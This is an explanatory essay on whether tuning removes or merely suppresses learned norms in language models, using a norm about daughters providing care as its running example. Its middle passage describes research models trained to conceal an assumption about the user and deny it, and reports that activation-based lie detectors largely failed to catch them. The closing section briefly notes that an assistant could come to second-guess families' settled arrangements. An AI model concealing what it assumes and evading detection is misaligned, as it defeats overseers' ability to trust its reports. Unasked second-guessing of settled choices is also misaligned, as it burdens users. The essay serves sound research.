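Tuning may have removed the norm that daughters should do the caring, or it may have suppressed the norm, keeping it out of some answers while it still shapes others. If the norm was removed, no test would bring it out, and the model would treat sons and daughters alike in rotas, stories, scored continuations and answers to questions such as "Which days should my sister do?" If the norm was suppressed, the assistant would split the rota and say that sons and daughters have equal duties, but still write "even his son helped" in its stories.

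The norm may instead be *outweighed* by a value that tuning added, such as fairness between siblings. Both values then affect the answer, and a small change to the prompt can shift it. The assistant would cut the son's share sharply if told that he lives twenty minutes further away, but would barely cut the daughter's if told the same about her. Finally, the norm may *never have been the model's default*. The base model may have taken the request for the start of an old-fashioned advice column and predicted what the columnist would say. If so, the preference should appear or disappear depending on who seems to be writing, both before and after tuning.

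Behavioural tests cover only the settings that somebody thought to try, so it is hard to tell from them whether tuning has removed a value or only suppressed its expression. Researchers have therefore also looked inside models, and trained them further to see whether the value returns.

### Reading a norm and using it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a property of the text from that list:

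P(norm present | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ again turns any number into a probability. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, such as passages that presuppose the norm and their matched controls, without changing the model. If the probe classifies new passages correctly, the activations contain information about the norm.

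The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Another way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for the controls from the average for passages with the norm. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is writing is called *steering*. If adding it gives the daughter more days on the rota and subtracting it gives her fewer, the direction affects behaviour, as the direction in the experiment on beliefs about the self did. But steering can work through a shortcut. A direction for the norm about daughters would be suspect, for example, if it merely made the model write in a Victorian style. *Steering Geometry* (2026) checks for shortcuts by comparing the directions for different values with the pattern of compatible and conflicting values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values.

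A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Probing for norms also has the same problem as reading tests, because a probe may detect only that the model has understood a presupposition.

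Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that a truthfulness probe relies on in Google's Gemma 2 (nine billion parameters) with those that affect the model's own "True" or "False" answers. They split the model's activations into 16,384 simpler features, then ranked them by how strongly the probe's weights drew on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones.

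Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. Replacing certain activations changed the models' counts, even though a probe could recover little about the count from those activations. So a norm may remain after tuning even if a probe finds no trace of it in the tuned assistant.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's sex, so they knew what the model was concealing. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the model wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information.

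The researchers built 13 models with hidden assumptions or habits and tested four lie detectors on them. The three that used activations or output probabilities had typical accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models told to lie. The fourth, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. The assumption about the user is a supposed fact rather than a norm, and the concealment was deliberate. Still, this is a clear case of suppression, and an ordinary translation exposed the assumption.

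### Bypassed or outweighed

In the classic study of what preference tuning changes inside a model, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it classified new comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched the model's parameters for vectors pointing the same way as the probe. When the input activates one of these vectors, the model becomes more likely to produce insults and swear words.

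Lee and colleagues next tuned the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the parameters hardly changed, and the toxic vectors remained almost intact. Many tiny adjustments across the layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered those vectors less. They concluded that the capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". They suspect the changes were small and spread out because preference tuning penalises a model for moving far from where it started.

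Later tests complicated this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to eight billion parameters. In each untuned model, they set the 256 most toxic *neurons* (the units that write such vectors into the activations) to their post-tuning activity levels. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as tuning did. After tuning, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. Part of the net reduction came from neurons that point away from toxicity and had become more active.

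That looks more like a value being outweighed than a few bad components being bypassed. However, toxicity is convenient to study because it has its own vocabulary and hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while a norm about daughters has neither. Both studies also tuned their models specifically against toxicity, whereas ordinary tuning seldom covers care rotas.

### When the topic goes unrecognised

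In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report that tuning worsened a model's result on an indirect test. They compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) on 9,232 prompts. Some prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Others gave it the same kinds of words and asked it to pair them. Tuning cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of stereotyped pairings, which would be 50% if the model paired words at random, from 64.1% to 91.4%.

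Sun and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that "black" and "white" are also colours. Using the eight-billion-parameter versions, they copied the activations for these words into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the base model slightly favoured race, while those from the tuned model favoured colour. They propose that tuning taught the model to avoid stereotypes when it represents the topic as race, and that the word lists don't trigger this behaviour. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", and stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This is stronger evidence than a probe would have been, because the replacement changed what the model did.

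But if the tuned model treats the words as colours, it may be pairing "black" with "guilty" because of what English associates with darkness rather than any association with Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, below chance. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm, but it doesn't show which value the model absorbed. They also studied just one pair of ambiguous words in one family of models.

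"Daughter" is not ambiguous in this way, but a similar gap could still arise if tuning has linked equal treatment to requests that seem to be about gender. A request for a rota for "his son and his daughter" may seem to be about gender, while one for "Luis and Ana" may not, so a test should include both.

### What returns with further training

If tuning only suppresses a value, a little more training might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that tuned models are elastic and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They analyse an idealised model trained on several datasets and then disturbed by a small amount of new data. Under simplifying assumptions, the disturbance affects each dataset according to

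F ∝ |D_i| · Δ_i

where |D_i| is the size of dataset *i*, Δ_i is how far the model moves away from it, and F is the same for all the datasets. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the tuning data, the disturbance moves the model 10,000 times as far from the tuning data as from the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiff one hardly stretches.

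In one experiment, researchers saved versions of a model at three points during tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Returning a model to an earlier state was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. However, that earlier state was a previous stage of tuning, not the base model.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews lost their positivity fastest at first, and then the decline slowed. This *rebound* was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. If the same effect applies to norms, what a model learned from a century of novels could outlast tuning on a few thousand polite conversations. But the negative reviews also trained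 the models to be less positive, and the most positive models had the most positivity to lose.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that rebound works in both directions. Models first trained to behave badly lost the bad behaviour within a few steps of training on harmless answers. Models also lost safe behaviour faster if they had learned it from answers written to a fixed template instead of varied ones. This happened even when the second round of training used general requests unrelated to safety, so it was not simply a result of training the models to be unsafe.

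Huang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that quick relearning means the old behaviour stayed intact. After the second round, they chose models whose scores were back near the starting level and trained them again on the original material. These models relearned faster the longer the first round had been. On their account, earlier training changes which wordings a model favours within good answers and within bad ones. These preferences can speed up relearning even if the model keeps no complete copy of the old behaviour.

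Facts allow a stricter test than norms do. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports an experiment in which models were made to "forget" facts from pretraining, retrained on some of those facts and tested on the others. Their accuracy on the others returned to more than 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The models could hardly have inferred these facts from the retraining examples, so they had probably kept the information. Norms are less independent of one another, so a model retrained on stories in which wives nurse their husbands might extend the idea to daughters, even if it had never held the norm about daughters.

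The form of the retraining text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten information returned after training on sentences with the same structure about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in a different format. Retraining on sermons could therefore fail to revive a norm that retraining on novels would revive.

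The best way to tell whether tuning has removed something from a model is to compare the tuned model with one that never learned it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) studies skills such as Korean and arithmetic, and *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of its authors, describes the key experiment. The researchers trained two models to reproduce the output of a third that had never learned a skill. One started from parameters that already contained the skill, and the other from random parameters. Both ended up giving nearly the same output as the third model. But with further training, the first regained the skill quickly, while the second took about as long as the third model to learn it.

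For the norm about daughters, the comparison model could be the one trained without any passages about caring for parents, then tuned in the same way as the assistant. If the assistant picks up the norm from 50 stories and the comparison model needs 400, the assistant evidently had a head start, though this might come from a broader association between women and care.

### How shallow is tuning?

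The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, underlies much of this research. According to the hypothesis, as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. The original evidence was LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. An expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that people judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

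Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. In three families of models, performance on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more tuning examples, following a power law. Suitable tuning also made models much better at using knowledge absent from their pretraining. Defenders can answer that the hypothesis doesn't specify how little tuning should be enough. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to make it precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. Tuning made that program far shorter. On this reading, tuning makes abilities that the base model already had much easier to reach.

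The hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities, so these results don't directly concern values. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) comes closer. It found that shallow changes alone, which affect how a base model selects its next token, were enough to make the model safe and non-toxic but left a gap on mathematics and factual questions. If norms behave like safety, tuning could greatly change an assistant's answers about daughters while changing very little inside the model.

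### The four outcomes for one norm

The table lists the results that would support removal and those that would support suppression for the norm about daughters. It also lists the closest observation for any value that texts leave unstated.

| Outcome | Results that would support it | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The tuned model treats sons and daughters alike on every measure, and relearns the norm no faster than a model that never had it. | Nobody seems to have shown this for an unstated value. |
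| Suppressed | The base model favours the daughter. The tuned model rejects the norm when asked but still favours her on the rota or in stories. | GPT-3.5 praised African Americans when a prompt named them, but its judgements of their dialect were about as harsh as GPT-3's. |
| Outweighed | The rota is even, but weaker excuses release the son than the daughter. Steering against fairness brings back the preference for her. | The evidence concerns toxic language, which is not an unstated value. |
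| Never the default | The base model favours the daughter only when the text suggests a traditional writer, and the tuned model does so only in such a role. | ChatGPT presupposed different things when writing as Le Pen and as Schlein, but nobody compared it with its base model. |

The dialect result is the strongest of these observations, but it doesn't prove suppression. Human feedback may have taught GPT-3.5 a separate habit of speaking well of a named group without changing its judgements of dialect. In that case, a developer who looked for a mechanism suppressing those judgements would not find one.

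The last outcome may be common, because a model need not have any settled default. Before Wu and colleagues trained their ten models, no belief about the self dominated the models' choices. In six of the ten, changing the system prompt changed which belief the model chose most often. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) offers a way to study this inside a model. It computes one direction for a value the model expresses unprompted and another for the same value when a prompt asks for it, then separates what the two directions share from what is unique to each. If an assistant's advice about daughters and its imitation of a village priest relied mostly on the same direction, changing one would probably affect the other.

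### What each remedy changes

Filtering the pretraining text is meant to stop a model from learning a norm. The post on distillation argues that this is one of the few approaches that work, and suggests that probably no method that takes little compute can reliably remove what a model has already learned. The evidence comes from skills such as Korean, which is far easier to find in a corpus than an unstated norm. A filter that deleted explicit statements about daughters would probably delete objections to the norm as well. The remaining text might then consist mostly of stories in which the norm goes unchallenged.

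Developers could instead add notes to old novels explaining which norms their writers took for granted. If models infer what kind of author wrote a text, such notes should lead them to associate those norms with particular writers rather than adopt them. The closest evidence is indirect, since the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found came from new documents, not from notes on existing texts.

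Stating the opposing norm, with reasons, adds a value that may outweigh the old one. Tice and colleagues' documents gave reasons for good behaviour, but the experiment did not compare them with documents that gave none. Bare statements may not be enough, since the ratings Nie and colleagues used substantially affected judgements of real conflicts in only one of three models. Varied wording may help, since Huang and colleagues found that models lost lessons sooner when they were taught with a fixed template.

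Training on indirect tasks targets the behaviour itself. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama on 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, with replies that treated the words as referring to race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to about 42%. When they trained only the earlier layers, agreement with openly stated stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and the model failed to give a clear answer in 3.7% of cases. Training all the layers raised that failure rate to 16.8%. The association remained, but the model became more likely to recognise that the topic was race. Sun and colleagues think this allowed the caution the model had already learned to take effect.

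For care, the equivalent would be examples in which an assistant notices that a request mentions only the sister and asks whether anyone else can help. Too many such examples could produce an assistant that questions families who have already agreed on an arrangement, much as the presupposition checkers "corrected" true beliefs. The model might also learn to write balanced rotas without changing how it handles other tasks. To find out, researchers would have to test it on tasks left out of training, such as stories about a sick father.
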